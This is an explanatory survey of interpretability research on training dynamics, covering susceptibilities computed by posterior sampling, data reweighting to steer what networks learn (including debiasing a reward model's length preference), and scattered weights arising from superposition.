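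States can be useful even if they don't describe a mechanism. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) assigns states to a series of models, each trained on a successive period of a changing data stream. Models did better on data from other periods in the same state than on data from periods in a different state. This links the states to behaviour, provided the periods compared are equally far apart, because data from neighbouring periods are usually more alike.

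### From a learning event to its mechanism

The maps come closer than the clusters to passing the prediction test, because states learned from most of the smaller Pythia models also picked out the two failed runs at the largest size. The carry cluster comes closer to passing the test for mechanism, because carrying, unlike a statistic such as average weight, is a definite step in addition. But the cluster shows only which examples need that step, not which parts of the network perform it. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not intervene on the network, for example by undoing its movement along one direction and checking whether it lost the ability to carry while still adding other digits correctly.

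*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* describes an informal experiment in which researchers recorded every weight change in a small language model and looked for unusually large ones. Matching these changes to whole batches was too noisy to work, but matching them to single examples worked better. One neuron's weights changed sharply whenever the text contained "war". Disabling this neuron changed the prediction in 56% of the 232 cases where the model predicted "war" either before or after it was disabled. Looking at the neuron's activity alone had not revealed this effect.

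The neuron also affected many words unrelated to "war". The method failed in an early layer, where disabling one neuron changed predictions of 330 tokens. The weight changes had identified only eight of them.

Some learning doesn't lower the loss on any example at first. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) found that networks learned features for intermediate steps of a calculation before their loss began to fall. Disabling individual features harmed performance, so the networks needed them. Tracking each example's ordinary loss would have missed these features as they formed, because an intermediate step may be useless until the network can do the rest of the calculation.

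Minniti and colleagues changed the order in which a network learned tasks by changing its training data. They gave the network pairs of tasks in which the answer to a simpler task was used to compute the answer to a combined one. When both tasks came up about equally often, the network learned the simpler one first in all 96 cases, pooled over three seeds. When the combined task came up five times as often, the network learned it first in 73 of the 96. In these artificial tasks, the order of learning therefore depends heavily on the data, not just on the seed.

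They use the term "quantum" for a reusable computation that a network gains in one sudden step. To look for quanta in a less artificial case, they trained a small transformer to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. For each prediction, they calculated how much each training step should lower its loss, using a method similar to the first term of POLCA. They then broke these figures down into 13 units, each with a list of the predictions it helps and a curve showing when in training it helps them.

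Treating each unit as either needed or not needed for a prediction lost some detail. The units explained between 45% and 53% of the variation in each layer, while the same number of unrestricted patterns explained 75% to 79%. A simpler model built from the units agreed with the transformer on 85% of individual tokens, but got only 46% of whole numbers right, compared with the transformer's 70%. Deleting the connections between units lowered the simpler model's accuracy by 8 percentage points, so the connections matter in that model, but this doesn't show that the transformer contains the same ones.

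In a separate experiment, the team used units to guide the training of another transformer, which raised its accuracy on whole numbers from 84.9% to 94.7%. But these units came from a hand-written program, not from the 13 the team had recovered. Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the recovered units stay the same across runs, so a transformer trained from another seed might break down into different ones.

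## Measuring a trained network by the fluctuations around it

Training noise is awkward to measure with because the batches determine its form. Researchers can instead add random noise of a known kind to a trained network's weights and record which measurements change together. If changes to an attention head that raise the overall loss also tend to worsen the prediction of closing brackets, that head probably helps to predict them. Researchers at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, developed the most complete version of this idea. They and their collaborators have used it to look for circuits and to change what networks learn.

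### Letting the weights wander

Completely free noise would soon ruin the network, so the researchers sample from a localised posterior. This is a probability distribution that favours weights with a low loss that are also close to the trained ones:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w\*‖² )

Here w\* are the trained weights and L is the loss. The inverse temperature, nβ, sets how strongly a higher loss lowers the probability of a weight setting. At nβ = 30, raising the loss by 0.1 makes a setting about 20 times less likely. The last term keeps the weights near w\*, with strength γ.

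To draw samples, the researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which works as follows:

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Pick a random batch, compute the gradient of its loss, and multiply it by nβ.
3. Add γ(w − w\*), the pull of the leash.
4. Move the weights against this sum by half the step size, ε/2.
5. Add a separate random number to every weight, with mean zero and variance ε.
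6. Record the quantities of interest and go back to step 2.

As a formula, with z for a list of independent standard normal numbers and L_B for the loss on the batch, each step is

w ← w − (ε/2) [ nβ ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w\*) ] + √ε z

The gradient and the term that keeps the sampler near the trained weights pull the weights back, while random noise pushes them away. With small steps and a long enough run, the sampler visits weight settings roughly in proportion to their posterior probability.

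The theory behind this work is singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings give the same function. It describes a solution by the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most δ higher. As δ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like δ^λ, where the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). For one weight with loss w², λ is 1/2, so making δ 10,000 times smaller makes the range of allowed weights 100 times narrower. With loss w⁴, λ is 1/4 and the range becomes only 10 times narrower.

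If two solutions have the same loss, the posterior assigns more probability to the one with the lower LLC. After n training examples, the ratio is about n raised to the difference between the two LLCs. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1/2, the ratio is about 100.

### From fluctuation to response

Suppose we give legal text slightly more weight in the training data and want to know how this would change the average of some quantity φ over the samples. We can work this out from the samples we already have, without sampling again with the reweighted data.

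Write the new loss as L + aΔL, where a is the size of the change and ΔL is the loss on legal text minus the ordinary loss. The change multiplies the probability of each weight setting by exp(−nβaΔL), apart from a rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For small a, this factor is about 1 − nβaΔL. With angle brackets for averages over the original samples, the new average of φ is

⟨φ⟩ₐ ≈ ( ⟨φ⟩ − nβa⟨φΔL⟩ ) / ( 1 − nβa⟨ΔL⟩ )

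Ignoring terms in a² and higher gives

⟨φ⟩ₐ ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβa ( ⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩ )

The last bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL, so

d⟨φ⟩/da = −nβ Cov(φ, ΔL)

This is the fluctuation-response identity. Physicists use the same relation to predict how a magnet will respond to a weak field from its fluctuations without one. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, divide the response by nβ and call the result the susceptibility:

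χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

We can check the identity on a single weight w with loss 2w², which has a curvature of 4. We set nβ to 100, leave out the leash, and have the change in the data add −2w to the loss for each unit of a. The posterior is a bell curve with variance 1/(100 × 4) = 0.0025. If φ is the weight itself, its covariance with −2w is −2 × 0.0025 = −0.005. The identity then gives a response of −100 × (−0.005) = 0.5 and a susceptibility of 0.005. The new loss confirms this response, because 2w² − 2aw has its minimum at w = a/2, so the average weight moves by 0.5 for each unit of a.

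### Which heads respond to which text

Baker and colleagues applied this to a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. For each head, φ is the rise in the overall loss when only that head's weights move. They compared it with the loss on one particular token in its context. If the susceptibility is negative relative to the head's average, changes to the head that raise the overall loss also make this token less likely, which they interpret as the head supporting the prediction. If it is positive, those changes make the token more likely, so the head seems to suppress it.

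The same token can get values of opposite sign in different contexts. In scientific papers, one head had positive values for "to" as an ordinary English word and negative values for "to" inside a typesetting command.

The team computed these values for 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, then used PCA on each of the two layers separately to find patterns shared by many tokens. The first component was nearly uniform across heads and explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It separated word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences from spaces and the beginnings of words.

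Part of this uniform pattern may come from how the team defines the susceptibility. They measure φ while only one head's weights move, but the average ΔL they subtract comes from samples in which the whole network moves. That average is the same for every head, so it adds a shared component to every head's susceptibilities. When every weight moves, the loss can rise most on tokens that are easy to predict, such as many word endings and closing brackets.

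The second component explained only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it separated the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, from the other heads. It was positive for exactly the five heads that earlier experiments had identified as the circuit and negative for the other eleven. If the signs were random, a split this exact in both layers would happen about once in 16,000 tries. The same component picked out the circuit in all four training seeds, although the heads had different positions in each. This is good evidence that the fluctuations reflect a real difference in mechanism. A third component matched heads known to help close brackets, but only partly.

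Susceptibilities barely correlated with the change in each token's loss when the team disabled a head completely. The team takes this as a sign that the method finds something new. The weak correlation could also mean that a susceptibility is a poor measure of what a head contributes to any single prediction, even if the average pattern over thousands of tokens is reliable.

### The same picture from four seeds

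In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed these values through training. Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, so it is a point in a 16-dimensional space. They drew the points with UMAP, which flattens the space while trying to keep neighbours together.

The result is a long, thin shape because the first component still explains most of the variation. As the induction circuit forms, tokens that complete repeated sequences move away from the rest and the shape thickens. The team also noticed a previously undescribed "spacing fin" made of spaces and line breaks, which they connect to the model counting these tokens.

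The researchers trained three more models with different starting weights and batch orders. The same kinds of tokens appeared in the same parts of the picture in all four models, with some differences. This comparison doesn't require matching heads between runs, because renumbering the heads doesn't change the distance between two tokens.

But the models also shared their text and their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The team acknowledges that the importance of spaces depends partly on this tokenizer, which often leaves them as separate tokens. The recurring shape could therefore come as much from the text as from the networks. The team compared the shapes mostly by eye, so it is also hard to tell how much they differ between seeds. A useful control would be to plot the same tokens using something simpler, such as their losses at different checkpoints, and see whether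 the picture looks similar.

### Five hundred groups of tokens

In *Towards Spectroscopy* (January 2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues extended the method to Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia language model. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens and removed the component that all heads share. Then they linked each token to its nearest neighbours and looked for groups with few links to the outside. Their measure, conductance, is roughly the share of a group's links that leave it. A group with 1,000 links, 100 of which leave it, has a conductance of 0.1, while a random group has a conductance of about 1.

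They found 510 groups. One contained the letters h, u, y, o and w used as variable names after a multiplication sign. The asterisk fell into different groups depending on whether it meant multiplication or marked emphasis. Most groups in a random sample of 30 had a single theme that described more than 90% of their tokens.

The team also compared the groups with SAE features and found a match for 259 of them (50.8%). The features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, because SAEs were available for it, so the matches probably reflect patterns in the text that both models learned. The groups from the 14M model also remained clustered in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, with conductance well below 1.

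Random groups are a weak comparison, though. Many of the 510 groups consist of one token in one kind of context, such as an opening bracket in a multiple-choice question. These tokens probably have similar gradients, so almost any disturbance of the weights would affect their losses in similar ways. Random directions worked surprisingly well in the experiments of Kangaslahti and colleagues, perhaps for the same reason. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the model uses different mechanisms for different uses of a bracket, but they did not trace or disable those mechanisms. Sampling with purely random disturbances of the same size would show how much the groups depend on the posterior.

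### Inputs that are easy to disturb

The method can also be applied to individual inputs. *Interpreting Complexity* describes tracking the loss on each input while SGLD moves the weights. The average rise in that loss, multiplied by nβ, is a version of the LLC for a single input. A large value means the network's answer to that input depends on precise weight settings.

In one experiment, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits from a training set in which 10% of the images had wrong labels. The network fitted those labels almost perfectly, so it must have memorised them. During sampling, the losses of the mislabelled images rose significantly more than those of the correctly labelled ones. A linear model that used the whole record of each image's loss identified the mislabelled images with over 95% accuracy, and 96% of the images it flagged were mislabelled.

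On a version of the data without deliberate errors, the images with the highest values were mostly misshapen or ambiguous digits. The values did not correlate with the images' losses before sampling, so they provide information that those losses don't.

The noise here reliably predicts which answers the network memorised. The post also suggests that memorised images rely on their own fragile circuits. A simpler explanation is that training on all the correctly labelled 7s pushes the network towards answering 7 for a 7 labelled as a 2. A small disturbance could then change the answer back to 7 even if memorised and correctly labelled images use the same neurons.

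### Running the calculation backwards

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data affects a network, they should also help to choose the data that produces a wanted change. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this the dual of interpretability. They arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with one row per measured quantity and one column per training example. If dμ is the wanted change in the measured quantities and dh lists the changes in the examples' weights, then, leaving out a constant factor,

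dμ = χ dh, so dh = χ⁺ dμ

The pseudo-inverse χ⁺ gives the smallest reweighting that produces the wanted change. For example, if there is one measured quantity and two training examples with susceptibilities of 3 and 4, raising the quantity by 1 requires adding 0.12 to the first example's weight and 0.16 to the second's, which gives 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.

Wang and Murfet first tried this on the 3-million-parameter model. They found the tokens that the second component links most strongly to the induction circuit, multiplied their weight in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models from scratch at each setting. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier and became stronger. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. They measured these changes from the heads' attention patterns,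 which don't depend on the susceptibilities.

The experiment confirms that this component is connected to the circuit. But most of the tokens involved complete a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and training that never rewards copying is unlikely to teach a network to copy. Selecting repeated sequences without any sampling might have worked just as well.

### Choosing between two rules for brackets

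The second experiment is more demanding because the two outcomes fit the training data equally well. Small transformers had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as ")(". A model could get every training example right by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two counts. The omitted strings show which rule it learned, because a model that checks nesting rejects them and one that only counts accepts them.

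Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 models that ranged from one rule to the other. They looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one solution much more than that of the other. Since the posterior puts more weight on solutions with a lower LLC, adding such examples should steer training away from the solution whose LLC rises more. Two kinds of string stood out, both of which are rejected by both rules. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the running count of closing brackets is higher for most of their length.

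The team generated more strings of each kind and trained 100 models on each modified dataset, using ten seeds and ten data orders.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | None |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 | More counting |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 | More nesting |

All 100 models learned to count when trained with extra "almost nested" strings. The other dataset shifted the results in the opposite direction, but less strongly. This is a success for prediction because no string in either dataset directly shows which rule to follow.

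The results supported the prediction better than the explanation. Extra "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of the nesting solutions and barely changed that of the counting solutions, as intended. The "almost equal" strings were meant to raise the LLC of the counting solutions, but the LLC fell for both kinds, and fell most for the nesting solutions. Nesting still became more likely, but not for the planned reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the added data changed the distribution too much for a formula that assumes very small changes.

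They also did not train on the exact weights the formula produces. They looked at the examples with large differences, described what these had in common, and generated new examples. The test therefore supports their reading of the susceptibilities more than it supports the formula.

### A prediction about grids

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, made a prediction about which data a network would learn from fastest. They trained a transformer on 16 × 16 grids of occupied and empty cells, mixing grids of different densities. In every grid, a connected path of occupied cells runs from bottom to top.

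The ordinary susceptibility mainly showed how well the model had adjusted to each density. The team therefore looked separately at cells that must be occupied for a path to exist, given the cells the model has already seen. For these cells, the susceptibility was higher at low density, which suggested that the model would learn about paths more effectively from sparser grids. When the team retrained the model with either more of the sparse grids or more of the dense ones, the models given more of the sparse grids learned to generate connected paths sooner, as predicted.

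### Debiasing a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers to train another model, and is itself trained on pairs of answers in which people or other models preferred one. Longer answers are preferred slightly more often in such data, and reward models tend to exaggerate this into a strong preference for length.

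The benchmark RM-Bench measures the problem with pairs of right and wrong answers. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is the right one in its Easy pairs and the wrong one in its Hard pairs. The team used the average losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs as their measured quantities, and aimed to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard. They used the formula to calculate a new weight for each of 74,508 training pairs, then retrained the model with those weights.

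| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

These results are averages over five seeds. The original model did worse than guessing on Hard pairs. The gain of 14.2 points has a standard error of 1.2, so seed noise can't explain it. The gap between Easy and Hard fell from 45 points to 17. Reweighting by length alone overcorrected and lost far more accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test.

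The improvement was uneven. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 36 points for chat but hardly changed for code. On safety questions that a model should answer, accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 96% to 52%. The team traced this largely to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the explanation by changing how they treated those pairs. A second target, which set separate goals for each subject, raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 10.2 points and improved overall accuracy on RM-Bench, but it lowered the score on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

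The team used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and looked at RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither test is fully independent. The reweighting was much larger than the theory strictly allows. For about 5% of the pairs, the formula gave a negative weight, so the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

The most informative result for reading noise is that weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in versions with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly in a model from another family. This makes the weights more useful in practice, but it suggests that they describe the training data more than the inner workings of one network. The study also doesn't link the bias to any component, because it measured losses on a benchmark.

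### Sampled noise is not training noise

These results come from noise that the researchers designed. The sampler adds the same amount of noise in every direction, and the fluctuation-response identity depends on this. Minibatch noise, by contrast, tends to be stronger where the loss is steeper.

If a change in the data pushes the weights equally hard along the two earlier directions, with curvatures of 1 and 10, the minimum moves ten times as far in the gentle direction. Equal noise spreads the weights in about the same ratio, so the covariance predicts the shifts correctly. Noise proportional to the curvature spreads the weights almost equally, so the covariance would predict almost equal shifts. A researcher who computed covariances from the weights saved in the last steps of ordinary training would therefore predict the wrong responses, unless they first corrected for the shape of the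 noise.

The sampler also has some minibatch noise, because it estimates its gradients from random batches. With the settings Baker and colleagues used (nβ = 30 and ε = 0.001), the update multiplies this noise by 0.015, while the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.032. The minibatch noise would be larger than the added noise only in directions where its standard deviation before scaling exceeds about 2, which is probably rare.

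A second gap lies between the samples and training. The identity predicts how the posterior would respond to new data, but SGD might respond differently. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the connection between the posterior and SGD is a hypothesis. The bracket experiment supports it, because all the retrained models were trained in the ordinary way. The unexpected fall in the LLC shows that the prediction can come true even when the reasoning behind it is partly wrong.

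### How much depends on the settings

The sampler's settings also affect the answer. Baker and colleagues used a leash strength of 300. In a direction with curvature h, the loss holds the weights with a strength of 30h, so the leash holds them more strongly than the loss does wherever h is below 10. With these settings, the response in the one-weight example falls from 0.5 to 0.14. The identity still holds, but it now describes a weight that moves less in response to the data because of the leash.

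Temperature raises a more basic problem, because there may be no single structure around a trained network for the sampler to reveal. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Dmitry's Koan* that explanations hold only at a given precision. At a low temperature, the weights stay so close to the trained ones that small details of the solution still matter, while at a high temperature they move far enough to destroy those details and leave only the sturdier parts of the computation. A list of 510 groups found at one temperature might therefore differ from the list found at another.

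Defenders of the method can accept this and treat temperature as a control, like the focus of a microscope. *Interpreting Complexity* takes this view and reports finding interpretable structure at several temperatures in a transformer trained on both modular addition and multiplication. Defenders can also point out that researchers have to choose some precision, and that sampling at least makes the choice explicit. These answers are reasonable, but they require researchers to repeat their analysis at several temperatures and report which findings persist. Successful retraining is a stronger reply because it shows that the chosen temperature revealed something useful, although it doesn't show that other temperatures would have given the same result.

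The sampler may also explore too little. For individual tokens, Baker and colleagues used four chains of 100 draws. Even if all 400 draws were independent, the measured correlation between two unrelated quantities would typically be about 0.05 above or below zero. The real error is larger because neighbouring draws resemble each other. They repeated the PCA on ten fresh samples of text and got stable results, but this only tests the choice of text. Rerunning the sampler on the same network with different random numbers would measure how much the results vary between runs. Longer runs would cost more, and they already estimate that analysing every head in one checkpoint of a 1.4-billion-parameter model costs around $5,000.

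Researchers can also add known noise while the network is still learning, as Levi, Bloch and colleagues did in *Noise Injection as a Probe of Deep Learning Dynamics* (2022). They attached extra nodes that fed random noise into a network through trainable weights, and followed those weights during training. The network went through distinct phases that depended on the strength of the noise. Unlike posterior sampling, this method keeps the ordinary training algorithm. But the noise enters through the network's activity rather than its weights, and the researchers tracked how the network as a whole learned, without looking for circuits.

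## Randomness left in the weights of a finished network

The weights of a trained network are irregular even without added noise. Some of this irregularity could be left over from the random choices and limited data used in training, and some could come from the computation the network performs. More data and longer training wouldn't remove the irregularity that comes from the computation.

Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira looked at this leftover randomness in a small network. Vaintrob described the results in *A tale of three theories*, an informal report from January 2026. The report gives a theory's predictions but not their derivation, which was unpublished at the time.

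### Removing noise from a list

The network receives a long list of numbers, one for each feature. Two or three are 1 and the rest are 0, with a little random noise added to each. The network has to return the list without the noise. The researchers generated fresh examples throughout training, so the network could not learn the peculiarities of a limited training set.

The network has a single hidden layer, where each neuron applies tanh(x)³, which shrinks small values far more than large ones. An input of 0.1 gives about 0.001, while an input of 1.5 gives 0.74, so weak noise mostly disappears and a strong signal gets through.

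Ordinary squared error would not work as a loss here. Suppose there are 3,072 features and two are present. Returning all zeros gives a total squared error of 2. A network that finds both features but is off by 0.05 on each of the others has a total squared error of about 7.7, so training would favour returning all zeros. Vaintrob and Teixeira rebalanced the loss to prevent this.

One experiment compared two networks with the same number of weights. The first had more neurons than features. Each neuron handled at most one feature, and the weights settled on five values, apart from tiny numerical errors. The second had 3,072 features and 1,024 neurons, which forced it into superposition. Its weights also formed clusters, with those leading into the hidden layer close to 0, 1.5 or −1.5, but within each cluster the weights were scattered almost at random.

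The training set can't have caused this scatter, because the data were effectively unlimited. Unfinished training can't have caused it either, since both networks had reached a minimum of the loss. Random starting weights alone don't explain it, because the network with more neurons presumably had them too and still became regular.

### Frustration

Vaintrob explains the scatter with an idea from physics called frustration. In a simple example, three spins (tiny magnets that point up or down) interact so that each pair has less energy when its two spins point in opposite directions. Since there are only two directions, at least two of the three spins must match. Six of the eight possible arrangements have exactly one matching pair, and these six tie for the lowest energy.

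Four spins in a square, where only neighbours interact, have no such conflict. Alternating up and down satisfies every neighbouring pair, and there are only two ways to do it. On a large triangular grid, a huge number of arrangements are equally good, and they look disordered.

Features in a crowded layer conflict in a similar way. They interfere least when their directions are perpendicular, but 1,024 neurons leave room for only 1,024 perpendicular directions, so the network can't keep 3,072 features completely apart.

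Early in training, the weights settle into a coarse pattern that determines which end up near 0, 1.5 or −1.5. The theory predicts that almost any random pattern is close to optimal, as long as the right share of weights is near zero. Vaintrob reports that random patterns describe the trained network well, though he gives no figures. He also suspects that some patterns are slightly better than others for reasons the theory does not account for.

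He calls this a pattern of signs, but the important choice is which features each neuron responds to. The signs themselves matter little, because in the theory all the large weights into a neuron have the same sign, and reversing it together with the signs of the neuron's outgoing weights doesn't change the output.

This choice then shifts every weight slightly. Suppose each feature uses 50 of the 1,024 neurons (an invented figure). Two random features share 2.4 neurons on average, but some pairs share none and others share six or more. When one feature of a pair is present, the neurons they share also raise the output for the other. The best value for a weight therefore depends on how much the features around it overlap, and since the overlaps are irregular, so are the best values.

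Physicists call disorder "quenched", or frozen, when it stays fixed in time. The usual example, which *Learning About Learning* (2026) describes, is a material whose impurities make the interaction between spins differ from pair to pair. The disorder in that material is present from the start, but in the denoising network it develops during training because there are too few neurons.

### What the scatter tells us

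In this experiment, scattered weights are a sign of superposition, and the width of the scatter shows where the network's regular structure ends. An explanation of the network should cover the centres of the clusters and the spread around them, but it doesn't need a separate reason for each of the three million weights into the hidden layer.

The scatter doesn't explain why the network has this pattern rather than another. The starting weights and the batches probably determine that, much as the starting weights influence which frequencies a network uses for modular addition. The report does not compare seeds, so this is a guess.

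Calling the scatter "noise" is also slightly misleading. Each weight sits where the loss is lowest for the given pattern, so moving every weight to the centre of its cluster would make the network worse, though Vaintrob doesn't report by how much.

Part of the scatter may have a structure that nobody has explained. The theory treats each weight's shift as the sum of many small random effects, so it predicts that every cluster will follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). The middle cluster roughly fits this prediction, but the two outer clusters don't, and each may contain two distinct kinds of weight. Vaintrob suggests that the theory is missing something and that the network is barely large enough for the theory to apply. When he tried 768 features and 512 neurons, with a more common nonlinear function and loss, he found a regular structure that he couldn't model.

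Superposition doesn't always make weights irregular, so regular weights are not evidence that a network has no superposition. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note, describes a fully trained network whose features formed regular pentagons, with five directions evenly spaced in a plane. This regularity disappeared when each feature was present much less often.

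These systems are easy to misread. A related toy network seemed to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced its advantage to a design quirk that mixed other inputs into the target answers. Without the mixing, the network did no better than one that computed only 50 of the functions.

*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that a network trained with a different loss did use superposition. Its neurons encoded features in a way that resembled a random sparse code, in which each feature uses a small random set of neurons. This supports Vaintrob's picture, although the paper calls the match with theory "suggestive rather than exact".

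### Comparing two seeds

If the seed determines the pattern, training a second network with another seed should help separate the pattern from the useful computation. Olah and colleagues tried this with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Their network only had to return its input, so ideally each feature would connect only to itself. Squeezing the features into so few dimensions creates extra connections, which the team calls interference weights.

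Two networks trained from different seeds both had clearly positive useful weights, but their interference weights were unrelated to each other. With longer training, the useful weights matched perfectly between the networks. The interference weights became more structured but still did not match.

But agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a weight is useful, because with some settings both networks reached the same arrangement, including the same interference. In a more complicated task, useful and interference weights also overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them. The team describes all these results as very preliminary.

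Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Its tokens and features affect one another through a shared channel of only 256 dimensions. They calculated the strength of each connection through this channel, which gave about 331 million "virtual" weights.

The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is plainly interference. It raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection changes the output, it makes the prediction worse.

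The team then removed virtual weights, starting with those that affected the output least. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But there was no clear boundary between noise and useful weights, because the size of the effects varied smoothly over about ten orders of magnitude. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights lowered the loss on average, although many of these estimates were too uncertain to confirm this.

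A single-layer model would therefore still have tens of millions of connections to explain. The researchers suspect that the problem comes from describing the model by its tokens and features, and that a better description would need far fewer connections.

### Explaining a network at a chosen precision

When there is no clear boundary between noise and useful detail, a researcher has to choose how much detail to explain. In *Dmitry's Koan* (2025), Vaintrob describes two extremes. Statistics about sequences of up to three or four tokens account for most of the difference in loss between an untrained model and an 80-billion-parameter Llama model, but few people would say these statistics explain Llama. At the other extreme, a complete explanation would have to include every accident of training.

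The essay lists four kinds of noise that an explanation has to allow for:

- The world is messy, so photographs are blurred and some labels are wrong.
- The training data are only a sample of all possible data.
- Training itself involves random choices.
- A network can usually only approximate an ideal function. ReLU neurons, for example, have to build a smooth curve out of straight pieces.

Frozen noise in the denoising network is most like this approximation error, because unlimited data doesn't remove it. The random choices in training probably determine only its exact form.

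Vaintrob complains that theoretical papers sometimes treat one kind of noise carefully and leave out the rest. For instance, researchers who use posterior sampling often set the temperature according to the number of training examples. This accounts for the noise from a limited sample but not for other kinds, which may be larger.

Explaining everything that lowers the loss would be too ambitious, because even memorising a single sentence lowers it. Measuring the loss on new text helps, but a quotation that many websites repeat can appear in both the training text and the new text, so a circuit that memorises it would count as general knowledge.

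The essay proposes testing explanations on weakened versions of the model:

1. Choose a loss somewhat higher than the trained model's.
2. Use posterior sampling to find random weights near the trained ones that give about that loss.
3. Repeat the interpretability experiment on the weakened network.

Vaintrob expects this to remove memorised details before general mechanisms, because the details require very precise weights and lower the loss only a little. Earlier checkpoints also provide weaker networks, but he thinks they are less suitable because a network may learn special cases before general rules.

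Suppose a researcher thinks that a model's later layers don't need a certain kind of information, and tests this with activation patching. Patching raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, partly because the copied values don't quite fit. The researcher then repeats the test on a weakened network whose loss is already 3.2. If patching makes that network no worse, the explanation is complete at that level of precision, missing only details that the weakened network has also lost.

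Vaintrob proposes this test in the essay but doesn't try it there, and isn't sure that loss is the best measure of precision. Some transformers can lower their loss just by scaling up their output scores, which changes only their confidence.

### When discarded detail matters

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, including Vaintrob and Teixeira, 2026) proposes a research agenda based on the idea of precision. It borrows from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe a system in less detail while preserving its large-scale behaviour.

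Small SAEs can blend concepts that larger ones separate, so Greenspan and colleagues want tools that track features across levels of detail and show which of them matter for a given behaviour.

Above all, they want a guarantee, which they call separation of scales, that changing only the discarded details can alter a chosen behaviour by no more than a known amount. A good average result doesn't provide this guarantee. Turner and colleagues' pruning raised the average loss by 0.01, which could mean that every prediction became slightly worse. It could also mean that the loss rose by 5 on one token in 500, making the correct answer about 150 times less likely there, and stayed the same on all the others.

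Physicists call a quantity dangerously irrelevant if it shrinks as a description becomes coarser but still affects large-scale behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues list features of this kind among the ways their approach could fail. They plan to build a toy model and a general tool, and they acknowledge that guarantees that hold in idealised cases may weaken in real networks.

Olah and colleagues face a similar decision about interference weights. They think researchers studying alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended) can probably ignore these weights, but are not fully convinced. Interference might also be one cause of adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

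An attacker can search for the rare inputs on which a network does badly, so a low average loss offers little protection. In the denoising network, moving every weight to the centre of its cluster might barely change the average loss but ruin the outputs for the few combinations of features that share the most neurons.
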